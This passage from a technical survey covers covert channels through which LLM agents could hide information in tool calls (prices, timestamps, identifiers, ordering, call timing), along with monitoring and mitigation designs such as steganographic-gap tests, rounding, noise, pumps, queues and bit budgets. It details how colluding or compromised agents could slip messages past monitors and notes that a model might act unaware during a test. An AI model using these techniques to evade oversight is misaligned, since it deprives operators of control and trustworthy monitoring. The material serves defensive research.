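This calibration works without a formula for the innocent distribution, but it needs at least about 1,000 control sessions that resemble future innocent ones. A new model or tool could make these sessions out of date. Agents built on the same model may also respond to the same market news in the same way, and a test for statistical dependence could mistake this for coordination. Ghanem also plans to test the detector against an adversary that keeps changing its method to avoid detection. Ghanem has not yet published measurements, and labels the paper's result tables as placeholders, so nobody knows how well the design works.

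### Measuring who benefits

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, study the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which could contain hidden content that only the model understands. Finding a distribution of innocent reasoning to compare it with is circular, because somebody would first have to know which reasoning was innocent. They therefore look at what a message enables its readers to do.

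The test needs two readers. The Receiver may know a hidden code, while the Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both perform some task with and without the message, and the tester measures how much the message helps each one. If I_rec is the Receiver's improvement and I_sen is the Sentinel's, then

steganographic gap = I_rec − I_sen

Dividing the gap by I_rec gives a normalised gap. A value of 0 means the message helped both readers equally, and 1 means it helped only the Receiver.

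Because current models have only limited ability to hide their reasoning, Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on artificial cases. In the first, they gave the Receiver ordinary reasoning and the Sentinel the same reasoning with some words in a simple cipher. When the same model played both roles, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were in cipher to 1 when all of them were. When the Sentinel was a weaker model, the gap could be negative, because the weaker model depended more on the reasoning and so gained more from it.

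In the second experiment, models learned to track a series of coin flips using private code words. The normalised gap between a model with a large codebook and a Sentinel that had no code words was 0.92. It fell to 0.29 when the Sentinel had half the codebook. In the third experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to reason in a cipher about a secret input that would activate a backdoor in a program. The gap grew with more cipher training. It was smaller for Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than on the newer GPT-5, possibly because models from the same family can partly decode each other's cipher.

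A Sentinel can also improve. With more time to think about the coin-flip reasoning, it worked out the code words more often and the gap shrank. Anwar and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite the reasoning so that the Sentinel could use it and it stayed as useful to the Receiver, which nearly eliminated the gap.

None of these experiments uses numbers in tool calls, but the method could apply to such numbers. Suppose an operator suspects that courier prices carry information about the manufacturer's bank balance to later runs of the same model. The operator shows past bookings to a copy of that model and to a trusted model, and asks each whether the manufacturer was short of cash at the time. Without the prices, both are right half the time. If seeing the prices raises the copy's accuracy to 65% and the trusted model's to 52%, the gap is 13 percentage points and the normalised gap is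 0.87. With about 250 independent questions for each model, the 13-point gap would be three times its standard error.

For such a test, Anwar and colleagues require that the tester can intercept the message and replay it to both readers, that the readers' responses cause no irreversible harm, and that any effect shows up during the test. An operator can usually meet these conditions when the receiver is one of its own agents, but not when it is a courier firm whose systems the operator doesn't control. The receiver must also try its best, because a model that recognised the test could act as if it had learned nothing from the prices.

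More importantly, there can be a leak even when the gap is zero. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and was not supposed to mention nationality. It learned to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, and used the tone to predict the biased loan decisions with about 90% accuracy. The Sentinel could read the tone as easily as the Receiver could, so there was no positive gap. Similarly, the test would find no secret code in the prices of an agent that simply offers less when its employer is short of cash. For this kind of leak, I_sen itself is the useful figure because it measures how much an outsider learns.

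The result also depends on the question being asked. Anwar and colleagues encrypted the words in some reasoning but left its numbers readable. The gap stayed near zero for solving the original problem, which depended on the numbers, but was large for spotting remarks that showed the model knew it was under evaluation. Similarly, an operator who asks only about the bank balance would miss a password hidden in the same prices.

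## How far can restricting the numbers close the channel?

If an agent cannot choose a number, nobody needs to test whether that number carries a message. An operator can therefore limit the agent's choice of numbers in every call without knowing whether anyone is using them to send messages. How strict the limits should be depends on how many bits the agent could still hide under each one and how much it would interfere with the task.

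Suppose the manufacturer's agent has to book a larger delivery and learns the courier's minimum price by haggling. The monitor doesn't have that minimum, so it accepts any price from $79.01 to $95.00 as reasonable. The choice among these 1,600 prices can carry 10.64 bits.

### Having trusted code set the number

Lampson proposed a rule called masking, which requires a confined program to let its caller determine everything the program puts into a legitimate or covert channel. Under this rule the customer would write their own bill, which Lampson admitted looks absurd. Industrial buyers already do this when they send a purchase order that states what they will pay, which the vendor can refuse. If the vendor publishes its rates, the customer or a trusted intermediary can calculate the bill from them.

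For the delivery, the agent would request a courier, and a program outside the model would look up the weight, the distance and the courier's rates and fill in $86.40. The agent can't influence the price, so the field carries zero bits of information from it. The agent can still convey information by booking or not booking.

The price carries zero bits from the agent only if the agent does not control the program's inputs. If the agent types in the weight, and five plausible weights lead to five different prices, it can again encode 2.3 bits in the price. The program must also ignore anything the courier should not learn. A pricing rule that lowers the offer when the bank balance is low would leak information about the balance even if the agent did nothing.

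With masking, the manufacturer loses the agent's haggling, and somebody has to write and maintain the pricing program. If a courier publishes no rates, the program could request a binding quote. Many choices, such as which of several good routes to take, have no formula. Lampson expected masking to be inefficient for covert channels too, since the system might have to slow a program down or make pointless disk accesses to hide its real activity. For customers who could accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead.

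Where no formula gives a single answer, a fixed rule for choosing among the acceptable answers has the same effect. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) shows why some such rule is necessary. If colluding agents can use any of M valid choices, they can convey at least log₂ M bits, however strictly the format is standardised. Tailor's remedy is a tie-break that the agent cannot influence, such as a public random number. The number depends on the earlier messages, so the agent cannot keep drawing until it likes the result. For the delivery, a program could offer the courier $80, then $81, and so on until the courier accepts. The list of acceptable options also has to come from outside the agent, because an agent that writes the list can use it to control which option is chosen.

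In Tailor's protocol, a small checking program rejects a message unless it is in standard form, with numbers at a standard precision, and includes proof that the sender followed the rules. In tests with small open models, a trained decoder tried to guess a hidden fact from the messages. It beat the best blind guess by 2 percentage points on summarising tasks, 13 on tool use, and 35 on both planning and negotiation, where the agents had more valid choices. The agents completed only 60% of the tool-use tasks exactly, compared with 92% of the summaries.

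Proofs are also slow. With a proof for every message, the median turn took 27.5 seconds. When Tailor required a proof only about every sixth turn, the other turns took a third of a millisecond. An operator that runs the pricing program itself does not need a proof that it was run.

### Identifiers

Reference numbers are among the easiest fields to remove from an agent's control, because their exact values don't matter to anyone. An agent that makes up a six-digit booking reference can choose among a million values, enough to carry 19.9 bits, but it can't choose the value if the booking system assigns the reference.

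The way a system assigns numbers can open another channel, though. Gligor describes one that used process identifiers, the numbers an operating system gives to running programs. Most systems added one for each new program. The receiver started two programs and checked whether their numbers were consecutive, which showed whether the sender had started one in between. In most systems this channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second. Booking numbers that count upwards have the same weakness. A customer who books twice can see how many bookings came in between, and an agent can influence that count.

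According to Gligor, the system can reduce the channel to a negligible rate, with negligible overhead, by picking unused numbers at random. Slowing the operation down would be worse, because programs use it constantly in ordinary work and the delay would affect every user.

Random assignment works poorly when the range is small. If a depot has 16 loading bays and 14 are taken, the next booking must get one of the other two, so an agent that holds some of the 14 can affect what the next customer sees. For small ranges, Gligor suggests also delaying the operations that read the identifiers.

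An agent can regain some choice of number if it is allowed to cancel a booking and try again. Getting b chosen bits into a random number takes 2ᵇ attempts on average. Two bits would take four bookings, which might pass unnoticed, but ten would take about a thousand.

### Menus and typed fields

If the agent has to make the choice itself, the operator can limit the agent to a short list of options. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system with such limits built in. FIDES labels all of an agent's data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. The main model does not read untrusted text. It can send a question about the text to a second, isolated model and specify what type of answer is allowed. For example, the question could be whether any of three emails requests a meeting, with yes and no as the only allowed answers.

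FIDES ranks the types by how much information they can hold. A Boolean (true or false) ranks below a list of named options, which ranks below free text. An operator's policy can then let a Boolean influence an important action while keeping free text out, because the Boolean limits the untrusted email's influence to one bit. Costa and colleagues designed this mainly to defend against planted instructions, but the same limit applies to how much secret information an answer can reveal.

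A data type that can't carry planted instructions can still carry a lot of hidden information. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) lets an isolated model pass integers and Booleans to the main one, since neither can contain a command. But a 64-bit integer can carry 64 bits of hidden information, six times as much as the courier's price. To limit this, the operator also has to restrict the values to a range or a list.

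Ten yes-or-no answers can carry ten bits, but FIDES does not count them. It labels combined data with the least restrictive type that covers all the parts, so ten Booleans together still have the label "Boolean". FIDES also does not stop an agent from revealing information through which tools it calls or in what order. Costa and colleagues considered a full ban on such leaks too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent that has read secret data from using any tool with publicly visible effects.

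The tests used AgentDojo, a set of tasks in office, travel, banking and chat software. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no security policies, a basic agent completed 84% of the tasks, averaged over the four settings. Enforcing the policies blocked all the planted instructions but reduced completion to 42%, while FIDES completed 50% with the same policies. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. The tests did not use typed answers, so these figures show how the labels and policies affected task completion.

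Fixed formats can even help an agent do its job. In one of Tailor's comparisons, agents that sent unrestricted messages completed 63% of the tasks exactly, and the decoder beat blind guessing by 32 points. Requiring a fixed format raised the completion rate to 83% and reduced the decoder's advantage to zero, though Tailor cautions that a better decoder might still beat guessing. Recording the messages for later audit, without blocking any, left the advantage at 32 points.

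The cost of a menu is easy to calculate for the courier's price. Suppose the courier's minimum is equally likely to be any amount from $79.01 to $95.00. The agent has to pay the lowest menu price at or above that minimum.

| Prices the tool accepts | Bits left | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount in cents | 10.64 | none |
| 16 whole-dollar prices | 4 | $0.50 |
| 8 prices, $2 apart | 3 | $1.00 |
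| 4 prices, $4 apart | 2 | $2.00 |
| 2 prices, $8 apart | 1 | $4.00 |
| $95 only | 0 | $8.00 |

Removing the first 6.64 bits costs 50 cents in total. After that, each bit costs twice as much to remove as the one before, and the last costs $4. Shrinking the menu is therefore a poor way to remove the last few bits. A program that finds the courier's minimum price itself also leaves zero bits in the field, without making the manufacturer overpay.

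### Rounding to what the task needs

The second row of the table is ordinary rounding. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) gave a principle for deciding how far to round. They wanted a firewall to alter network traffic just enough to destroy hidden messages, while leaving it accurate enough for its users. They called this level of accuracy minimal requisite fidelity. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001), where the team worked, the aim was to destroy hidden messages without waiting to detect them, because substantial damage may occur before anyone reacts.

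Fisk and colleagues distinguish structured data, whose parts have strictly defined meanings, from unstructured data such as images. In an image, human perception limits how much a monitor can change. In structured data, the specification shows which parts affect the receiving program, so a monitor can standardise the rest and completely eliminate certain channels. It cannot safely add noise everywhere, because a random change to a part the program uses breaks the communication.

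Agents' numbers include both kinds. A bank account number is structured, and changing one digit sends the money elsewhere. No specification sets how precisely a driver needs to know the pickup point, so the operator has to decide. The earlier call could carry 38 bits in its free cents, one-hour time window and 100-metre square. If the operator fixes the cents at zero, rounds the time to five minutes and keeps four decimal places of a degree, the time has 12 possible values and each coordinate about nine. This leaves 3.6 bits for the time and 6.3 for the location, or 9.9 in total. A hundred calls could then convey about 990 bits instead of 3,800. The rounding may move the pickup by up to two and a half minutes and about eight metres.

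The operator's monitor should round a payment offer before the courier sees it, and tell the agent what amount it sent. If it rounds after the agent and courier have agreed on $86.40, the courier is either owed 40 cents or overpaid by 60. Invoice amounts should not be rounded, because they have to be paid exactly.

For the larger delivery, rounding up to whole dollars leaves 16 defensible prices, which can carry 4 bits. Rounding does little against judgement slack. If the agent offers $3 less whenever the manufacturer is short of cash, the difference remains after rounding. A program that calculates the price without using the bank balance removes both the 4 bits and this unintended leak.

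### Adding noise

A monitor can also add random amounts. Fully random cents work as well as rounding, but smaller amounts of noise leave part of the channel open. Suppose the agent may choose any of the 16 whole-dollar prices, and the monitor adds $0, $1 or $2 at random. The courier sees one of 18 prices, from $80 to $97. The noise accounts for log₂ 3 bits of what the courier sees, so the capacity is

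C = log₂ 18 − log₂ 3 = log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits

This figure is exact, and an agent can reach it without errors by using only prices far enough apart that the noise cannot make one look like another.

Rounding each price up to the next of six values, $3 apart from $80 to $95, leaves the same 2.58 bits as adding noise. The average overpayment is $1.43 with rounding and $1.50 with noise, and noise sometimes pushes the price above the manufacturer's $95 limit. Noise has no advantage here, and it makes the firm's records harder to explain.

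Noise also averages out when the agent reveals the same fact repeatedly. The noise in this example has a standard deviation of 82 cents, but the standard deviation of the average over 25 bookings is only 16 cents. A courier could therefore easily notice that the agent had started offering $2 less for the same kind of job.

Occasional changes to the numbers can be more effective against parties who have not yet agreed on a code. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) considers hidden channels without a shared secret key, such as one that two parties use to exchange their first key. It proves that the number of errors needed to break such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the amount of innocent-looking data. In the worst case for the monitor, a stream 100 times as long requires ten times as many changes, so the share of altered values falls to a tenth.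 Spreading a message over more data therefore makes it more fragile, even if the message stays the same length and the monitor must place its errors at random.

The earlier square-root law limits how much an agent can hide from a monitor that only reads. Li and Craver instead conclude that an active monitor can postpone the first exchange indefinitely with a vanishingly small error rate. Two companies' agents might face this obstacle if they have never communicated. Li and Craver's law does not apply to parties that already share a key. An outsider who plants an instruction in an agent could include a key in it, and two copies of an agent with the same private instructions might also have one.

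Randomness can also make the defence unpredictable. Mazurczyk, Wendzel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* that a sender and receiver can test a fixed set of rules, find a method that none of them affects, and continue undisturbed. Applying more rules takes time and can delay ordinary traffic. Their dynamic warden therefore keeps only some of its rules active and periodically changes which ones at random. In their experiments, hidden transmissions took longer to finish than with a fixed warden that used a similar amount of computing power. Rotating the rules makes sense when a network doesn't have the computing power to apply every rule to every packet. Rounding three numbers in a booking takes almost no computing power, so an operator can do it every time.

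### Tests on a monitor for agents

Metere tested several of these measures in a monitor for agents' outgoing messages, images and sound. The monitor is part of software made by Enclawed, where Metere works, so the tests are not independent. The attacker in these tests has already compromised the agent, controls when it sends messages and knows how the monitor works, but cannot alter the monitor or the computer it runs on.

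Metere wrote fifteen programs that hide random bits in outputs, each with a matching program that tries to recover them after the monitor has processed the outputs. The main text tests used 20 trials for each method and setting, and a separate set on word choice and grammar used 40. The score is the percentage by which the monitor reduces the mutual information between hidden and recovered bits, after the Miller–Madow correction. A score of 100% means the recovered bits carry no measurable information about the hidden ones.

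By default, the monitor makes only changes that a reader would not notice, such as deleting invisible characters, and blocks recognisable passwords and keys. The other stages record what they would have done but let the message through. The average reduction in the text tests was 60.2% with these settings and 100% when every stage could act. Of the nine methods listed with a default result, five lost everything and four lost nothing, even though the monitor flagged all nine in every trial. (These nine average 55.6%, while the published average covers eleven channels.)

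The full setting's 100% applies only to the hiding methods that Metere tried. For some of them, the result should hold against any receiver. If the monitor turns every variant of a word into the same standard word, the receiver sees the same thing whatever the agent hid there. But the message may still contain other choices that the monitor does not standardise.

The image tests resemble rounding. Each colour value in an ordinary digital image is a number from 0 to 255, or eight bits. Cutting the values to seven bits stopped a sender that used only the lowest bit, but a sender that used the next bit still transmitted with 100% accuracy. Metere therefore chose six bits, which reduced both senders' accuracy to chance (50.6% and 50.0%) while changing each value by at most two units. Metere acknowledges that a sender could move up another bit. Each extra bit that the monitor removes doubles the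 largest change to the image.

Metere also tested a monitor that cut the value of only one randomly chosen colour out of three. The receiver still recovered 83.3% of the lowest bits, which is 0.35 bits of information for each bit the agent hid. Rounding a random third of an agent's payments would have a similarly limited effect.

The average brightness of an image is harder to restrict, because giving every image the same brightness would ruin the images. The monitor instead allows eight levels, which limits this channel to three bits per image. With two levels the limit is one bit, but a sender that hides only one bit per image succeeds with either eight levels or two. As with the 16 defensible prices, the agent has a real reason to choose, so the operator can only reduce the number of options.

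An agent can also hide information in the order of its outputs. Four images can be arranged in 24 orders, enough to carry 4.6 bits, and ten payments could be arranged in 3.6 million, enough for 21.8 bits. Metere's monitor sorts unsigned images by a code calculated from their contents. This removes the agent's choice of order, unless the agent can adjust the contents to produce a particular order. For the same reason, an operator who sorts payments by amount should restrict the amounts first.

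Rounding message send times left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Releasing messages at a fixed pace reduced the measured leak to zero but delayed them.

Metere did not test numeric fields, so the 100% result does not cover amounts, times or coordinates in tool calls. The closest of the fifteen methods uses the order of named fields in structured data. The monitor's text component also checks only the text of a message, and Metere notes that structured blocks and message metadata need their own checks. The monitor's optional rephrasing stage would help little with numbers, because it has to preserve the message's meaning and changing a price changes that meaning.

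Metere's monitor leaves images and sound unaltered if they have a valid digital signature from an approved program, and this part of the design could be useful for numbers. A pricing program could sign the amounts it calculates, and the monitor could round or reject every unsigned amount. This would protect exact prices from unnecessary rounding, but an attacker who controlled the pricing program could sign anything.

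### Restricting every output or only suspicious ones

Dimgba and Williams (2026) show in *StegoGuard-LM* that altering only the outputs a detector flags can give less protection than altering every output. They hid short messages in replies from two open language models and had a third model rewrite the replies. For one of their two ways of hiding messages in wording, rewriting every reply prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 messages.

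They then rewrote only the replies that a detector flagged. With the detector set to flag about 1% of innocent replies, rewriting stopped one of the 104 messages. A more sensitive setting stopped 72 but also changed 35 of 104 innocent replies. At the 1% setting, the detector caught half of all the hidden messages overall, including every message in a third group that used invisible characters, but it missed nearly all of these 104.

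These tests used only text, and a message counted as received only if the receiver recovered all of it, so some information may have survived even when the rewriting succeeded. The rewriting model was also told to preserve facts, which would normally include any prices or times in the reply. Rounding suits constant use better than rewriting does, because the operator can choose in advance how much each number may change, while rewriting may lose a detail that nobody thought to check.

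Dimgba and Williams also ran a four-round simulation in which the sender could switch to the other way of hiding a message in the wording if the message failed to get through. Across 48 replies, switching raised the bits recovered per round from 10 to 19 when the rewriting was fixed, and from 10 to 20 when it was partly random. The gain came from a few replies and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, an operator who rounds only the payment amount leaves an agent free to use the pickup time or the coordinate in the same call, so all three need limits.

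## How can timing and repeated calls be limited?

Even when an operator has restricted every field, an agent can still choose when to call a tool and how many times. If it can book a courier at any second within an hour, its choice of second can carry 11.8 bits, as much as the timestamp in the earlier example.

A gateway, the program that passes an agent's calls on to tools, needs separate controls for the timestamps inside a call and the time the call is sent. It can round or overwrite a timestamp, but to control the sending time it has to hold the call and decide when to release it. It must do both. If it holds a courier booking until 15:00 but leaves in a field showing that the agent created it at 14:37:12, the courier still learns when the agent acted.

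### Delays and extra activity

Operating system designers slowed some covert channels by making the system wait before it answered. Gligor describes this method mainly for channels in which one program uses up a resource and another finds out from an error message. Such errors are rare in ordinary work, so delaying only the error messages slows honest users very little.

In the courier example, the dispatch agent can signal to the support agent by spending so much of the budget that the approval tool refuses a refund. If approvals and refusals each take one second, the dispatch agent can send at most one bit per second. If the tool waits a minute before refusing, Millen's method gives a lower maximum of 0.073 bits per second.

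Gligor advises making such delays adjustable, partly because the same channel runs faster on faster hardware. Deciding where to put them is also hard. A delay in code that many operations share covers every route to the resource, but it has to be long enough for the fastest route, so it slows the others more than necessary.

Another method is to run extra programs that change the shared resource at random, so that the 75% reduction mentioned earlier no longer depends on what other users are running. These programs also slow the system. With agents, the method is only practical for harmless calls such as map searches, because a gateway can't book couriers that nobody needs.

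### Fuzzy time

Wei-Ming Hu of Digital Equipment Corporation developed fuzzy time, which makes every clock available to a program inaccurate. One of its targets was a channel through the bus, the shared connection between several processors and their memory. One program sends a 1 by flooding the bus with requests and a 0 by making none. A second program, on another processor, reads each bit by timing how quickly its own requests finish. The channel could carry more than 1,000 bits per second.

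Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* explains how fuzzy time works. The operating system holds back every event that a program could use to measure time, such as a timer signal or the arrival of data from a disk, and delivers them together at the next tick of an irregular clock. On Digital's VAX computers the ticks came 20 milliseconds apart on average, so the receiver could read about 50 signals a second instead of 1,000. The sender couldn't see these ticks, which made it hard to know when to start and stop each signal. The technique slowed the system by 5–6%.

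Hu reported that less than ten bits per second remained. Hu and a colleague told Gray that this figure came from running a program they had written to exploit the channel. It is therefore a lower limit on the capacity, since a better program might send more. Hu and Gray found the true capacity too difficult to calculate. Trostle (1993) modelled a computer with fuzzy time and predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second, although changes such as a redesigned scheduler could close or reduce it.

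Delays of 20 milliseconds would not hide much of what an agent does, because an agent can wait a minute before making a call. Fuzzy time also requires control over the receiver's clock. An operator may control the clock of a second agent on its own system, but not a courier firm's. Wu and Ford (2015), in *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland*, describe a cloud system that treats the two cases separately. It gives programs inside the cloud an artificial, predictable clock. For observers outside, it paces the programs' inputs and outputs and limits how fast information can leak.

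### The pump

Suppose the support agent passes customers' complaints to the dispatch agent, which knows the manufacturer's bank balance. Information should flow only from the support agent to the dispatch agent. But the support agent needs confirmation that each complaint has arrived, and the dispatch agent could send information back by confirming quickly or slowly.

*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) calculates how much information such confirmations can carry. If the dispatch agent confirms after either θ or 2θ seconds, the capacity is 0.694/θ bits per second, by the same Fibonacci count used for calls lasting one and two seconds. Adding delays of 3θ, 4θ and so on raises the capacity towards 1/θ bits per second.

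Kang and Moskowitz, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, designed a pump that sits between the sender and the recipient. It stores each message in a buffer and sends the confirmation itself. If it always confirmed at once, the recipient could let the buffer fill by reading slowly. Each new confirmation would then wait until the recipient took a message out, so the recipient could again signal through the timing of confirmations.

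The pump therefore delays its confirmations by random amounts. It sets the average delay to match the recipient's average response time over the last m messages, so the sender slows down before the buffer fills. The delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are most common but there is no maximum. If there were a maximum, the recipient could send a clear signal by waiting longer than that.

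To signal through the pump, the recipient has to shift an average of m response times or stay slow long enough to fill the buffer. According to Kang and Moskowitz, a buffer of n messages cuts the worst-case capacity to 1/n of its previous value, provided m is at least n. If the fastest confirmation takes one second, a buffer of 100 messages lowers the limit from 1 bit per second to 0.01. Kang and Moskowitz did not fully analyse a recipient that signals only by shifting the average, but judged that the limit would still hold. The pump causes almost no slowdown when nobody is signalling.

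The problem is easier to solve with agents because they send few messages. At 50 complaints a day, a buffer with room for 18,250 would take a year to fill even if the dispatch agent read none of them. A gateway could confirm every complaint immediately without revealing anything about the dispatch agent. But if the support agent needs an answer, the content of that answer can carry information regardless of when it arrives.

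### Releasing calls on a schedule

A gateway can hide when an agent acted by releasing calls at times the agent doesn't influence. With constant-rate release, it might send one call every half hour, however long ago the agent made it. The timing then reveals nothing as long as a call is always waiting, and in Metere's tests paced release reduced the measured leak to zero. An agent could still signal by leaving slots empty, because a gateway can't fill them with dummy bookings the way network equipment can fill them with dummy packets.

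The gateway can also collect calls and release them in batches. Suppose an agent makes exactly 50 calls a day and is free to make each one at any time. If the courier sees only how many calls arrive in each of k batches, the number of possible patterns is

(k + 49)! / (50! (k − 1)!)

and the base-2 logarithm of this number is the most that the timing can convey in a day.

| Batch released | Timing bits per day | Average wait |
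|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 312 | 30 seconds |
| Every 15 minutes | 131 | 7.5 minutes |
| Every hour | 62 | 30 minutes |
| Once a day | 0 | 12 hours |

If calls are sent in batches every minute, their timing can carry more information than the 200 bits in 50 prices with four free bits each. Hourly batches remove about 80% of the information in the timing, and many bookings for the next day could wait that long. But if the agent can mark calls as urgent to skip the wait, its choice of which to mark becomes another channel. The number of calls can also carry information, even with a single daily batch. If the agent may make anywhere from 0 to 50 calls, the number can convey 5.7 bits.

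Agents can also signal by slowing each other down, and fixed schedules can prevent this. Two agents might share an account that allows 100 map searches a minute. If one uses up the allowance, the other will notice. Giving each agent 50 searches a minute closes this channel but wastes any that either leaves unused. Gray describes the same remedy for the memory bus, where each of n processors gets a fixed 1/n of the time and can never use more.

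To reduce this performance loss, Gray proposed switching at random between fixed shares of the bus and ordinary competition for it. Gray's calculation assumes 100 clock ticks a second and 100 distinguishable signals. With no fixed shares, the channel's capacity is 664 bits per second, and it falls almost linearly to zero as the proportion of time with fixed shares rises to 100%. The operator can calculate how much leakage remains at each setting, which isn't possible with fuzzy time.

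### What a queue lets through

Another option is to pass calls through a queue that handles them one at a time, each for a random length of time. Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, calculated the most information that the timing can still carry. For a given average handling time, this capacity is lowest when handling times are exponentially distributed, at 1/e nats, or 0.53 bits, per average handling time. So even the most effective random handling times leave some of the channel open. A constant delay would hide nothing from a receiver who knows its length and can subtract it.

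The capacity also depends on how often the agent makes calls. *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival* gives the formula for an agent that makes λ calls a day through an exponential queue that could handle μ:

C = λ log₂(μ/λ) bits per day

The amount of information that timing can carry is highest when λ = μ/e, or about 37% of what the queue could handle. With an average handling time of one minute, μ is 1,440 calls a day. An agent that made 530 calls a day could convey 764 bits a day through their timing, or 1.44 bits per call. An agent that made only 50 could convey 242 bits a day, or 4.85 per call. Fewer calls lower the total, but each one can carry more because the agent has more moments to choose from.

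To reduce this to one bit per call for the slower agent, the operator has to lower μ to 100, which means an average handling time of 14.4 minutes. If calls arrive at random, they also queue, so each takes about 29 minutes on average. This leaves 50 bits a day, compared with 62 for hourly batches with a similar average wait.

An agent can usually see when a tool replies, and may be able to work out when its last call left the queue. This feedback does not increase the channel's capacity when handling times are exponential, but it can for other distributions. *Bits Through Queues With Feedback* (Aptel and Tchamkerten, 2017) gives a condition under which it does. An exponential distribution is therefore the safer choice for agents.

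The information in the timing adds to the information in the calls themselves. Anantharam and Verdú (1994) showed that a queue that passes on single bits at an average rate of μ per second can carry more than μ bits of information per second, because the receiver can read both the bits and the gaps between them.

### Predictive mitigation

A fixed schedule will be too slow for some work and too fast for other work. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, introduced a way to adjust the schedule while limiting how much information leaks through timing. Their mitigator predicts when outputs will be ready and releases them at those times, holding any that are ready early. If an output is late, the receiver learns something from the gap, so the mitigator moves to a slower schedule. It can keep leakage within any chosen limit, but this slows the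 outputs.

A simple example shows why the leakage grows slowly. Suppose the mitigator starts with one output a minute and doubles the interval after every miss. Nineteen misses then take at least 2¹⁹ − 1 minutes, which is almost a year, so at most 19 fit in a year. The receiver learns only when the misses happened. Specifying one of the 525,600 minutes in a year takes about 19 bits, so the timing can convey at most about 19 × 19 = 361 bits. If an agent could instead choose whether to fill each one-minute slot, the limit would be 525,600 bits. The mitigator's limit grows roughly as the square of the logarithm of the running time, reaching about 490 bits after ten years.

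This version works for a program with steady output. An agent that makes 50 bookings a day would miss most of its slots, and after ten misses the interval would be 17 hours. *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) extended the method to systems that answer requests by letting predictions depend on any public information. A tool could therefore predict its reply time from the request's arrival time, and a night without requests would not count as a miss.

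### A budget in bits

In Secure Xenix, each signal carried one bit and took between milliseconds and seconds, so slowing the signals down was an obvious defence. An agent makes far fewer calls, but each may carry dozens of bits. Halving the number of calls halves the leak and the work done. Rounding the three fields in the earlier courier booking cut its capacity from 38 bits to 9.9 without removing any calls. For agents, it makes sense to restrict the fields first, then release calls in batches where the work can wait, and then limit the total number of calls.

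An operator can limit the total information that repeated calls carry by using a leaky bucket, a rule for capping network traffic. Each destination has a bucket that drains at a fixed rate. Every call adds the number of bits it could carry, and the gateway holds back any call that would make the bucket overflow. If the bucket holds B bits and drains r bits a day, the calls released to that destination in T days can carry at most B + rT bits.

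Suppose an agent makes 50 bookings a day with one courier firm and chooses each price from 16 whole-dollar amounts, which leaves 4 residual bits per booking. Without a budget, the prices could carry 200 bits a day, or 6,000 in 30 days. A bucket that holds 60 bits and drains 40 a day reduces the 30-day limit to 1,260. The agent can make the first 15 calls at once, but only ten a day after that. Holding back the others would add 40 calls to the backlog every day. The operator could instead have a pricing program set those 40 prices, so that they add nothing to the bucket.

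The agent must not decide which ten calls keep a free price. There are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 calls out of 50, so a courier that could tell the agent's prices from the program's could receive another 33 bits a day from the agent's choice. The gateway can prevent this by choosing the ten calls at random.

A budget for each session would fail if the agent could start new sessions, because ten sessions with 40 bits each can carry 400 bits. Likewise, 50 agents with separate buckets that each drain 40 bits a day could send the same courier 2,000 bits a day. All agents that use a destination therefore have to share one bucket, and it must not reset when a session ends. A shared bucket still fails if a courier firm and a map service share their records, because the gateway would count the bits sent to each separately. A single budget for all outside services would cover that case, but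 unrelated tasks would then use up the same budget.

A shared budget can also create a new channel, because one agent can signal to another by using up the budget and making the other's call wait. Giving each agent a fixed share of the destination's budget prevents this, though some of the budget will go unused.

The budget is only as accurate as the estimate of how much each call can carry. The 4 bits above cover only the price. If the calls also pass through the queue with an average handling time of one minute, their timing can add 4.85 bits each, so each call can carry more than twice what the bucket records. Estimates from planted-secret tests are even riskier because they are lower bounds. In the earlier example with one price per session, a budget based on the test would allow about 250 times as many calls as one based on counting the free cents.

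### Two designs from 2026

*AgenticOS* combines several of these controls. It releases requests in fixed time windows and sends outputs in fixed-size blocks, filling short blocks with random data. Operators declare in advance how often an agent may make requests, and the system enforces resource budgets. For sensitive work, outputs must fit fixed templates or lists of allowed values. Its core gives agents processor time in predictable slices, which makes it harder for them to signal by competing for the processor.

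*AgenticOS* accepts that it cannot eliminate covert channels, so it aims to reduce them to a low rate. It also acknowledges that fixed windows may increase delays. The paper describes a conceptual architecture and reports no measurements, so it is not known how much information would get through or how much agents would slow down.

Tailor's verifier-bound protocol comes with a mathematical limit on the total leak. Let S be the secret and T the transcript of all accepted messages. A is the information that the agents are allowed to use, and R is a series of public random numbers. Before each message, the agent's information passes through a restricted summary, Zₜ, and fixed rules turn this into the message. Then

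I(S; T | A, R) ≤ Σ I(S; Zₜ | Hₜ) + Σ Lₜ

where Hₜ stands for A, R and all earlier messages. The left side is what the transcript reveals about the secret to someone who already knows A and R. The first sum is what the summaries reveal, and the second is an allowance for everything the checking program does not fully control. Tailor lists timing, tool use, the division of text into tokens, and actions that affect the agents' surroundings. The limit holds even if the agents adapt each message to the earlier ones, because every term takes the history into account.

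The theorem assumes that the allowances are large enough and that no message can bypass the checking program. If an operator allows half a bit per call for timing that can carry 4.85 bits, the calculated limit will be wrong. Tailor suggests that narrower time windows could reduce the timing allowance, but with some loss of responsiveness. When the allowances are zero, the limit depends only on the summaries, but these can still leak information if the agent has several valid choices.

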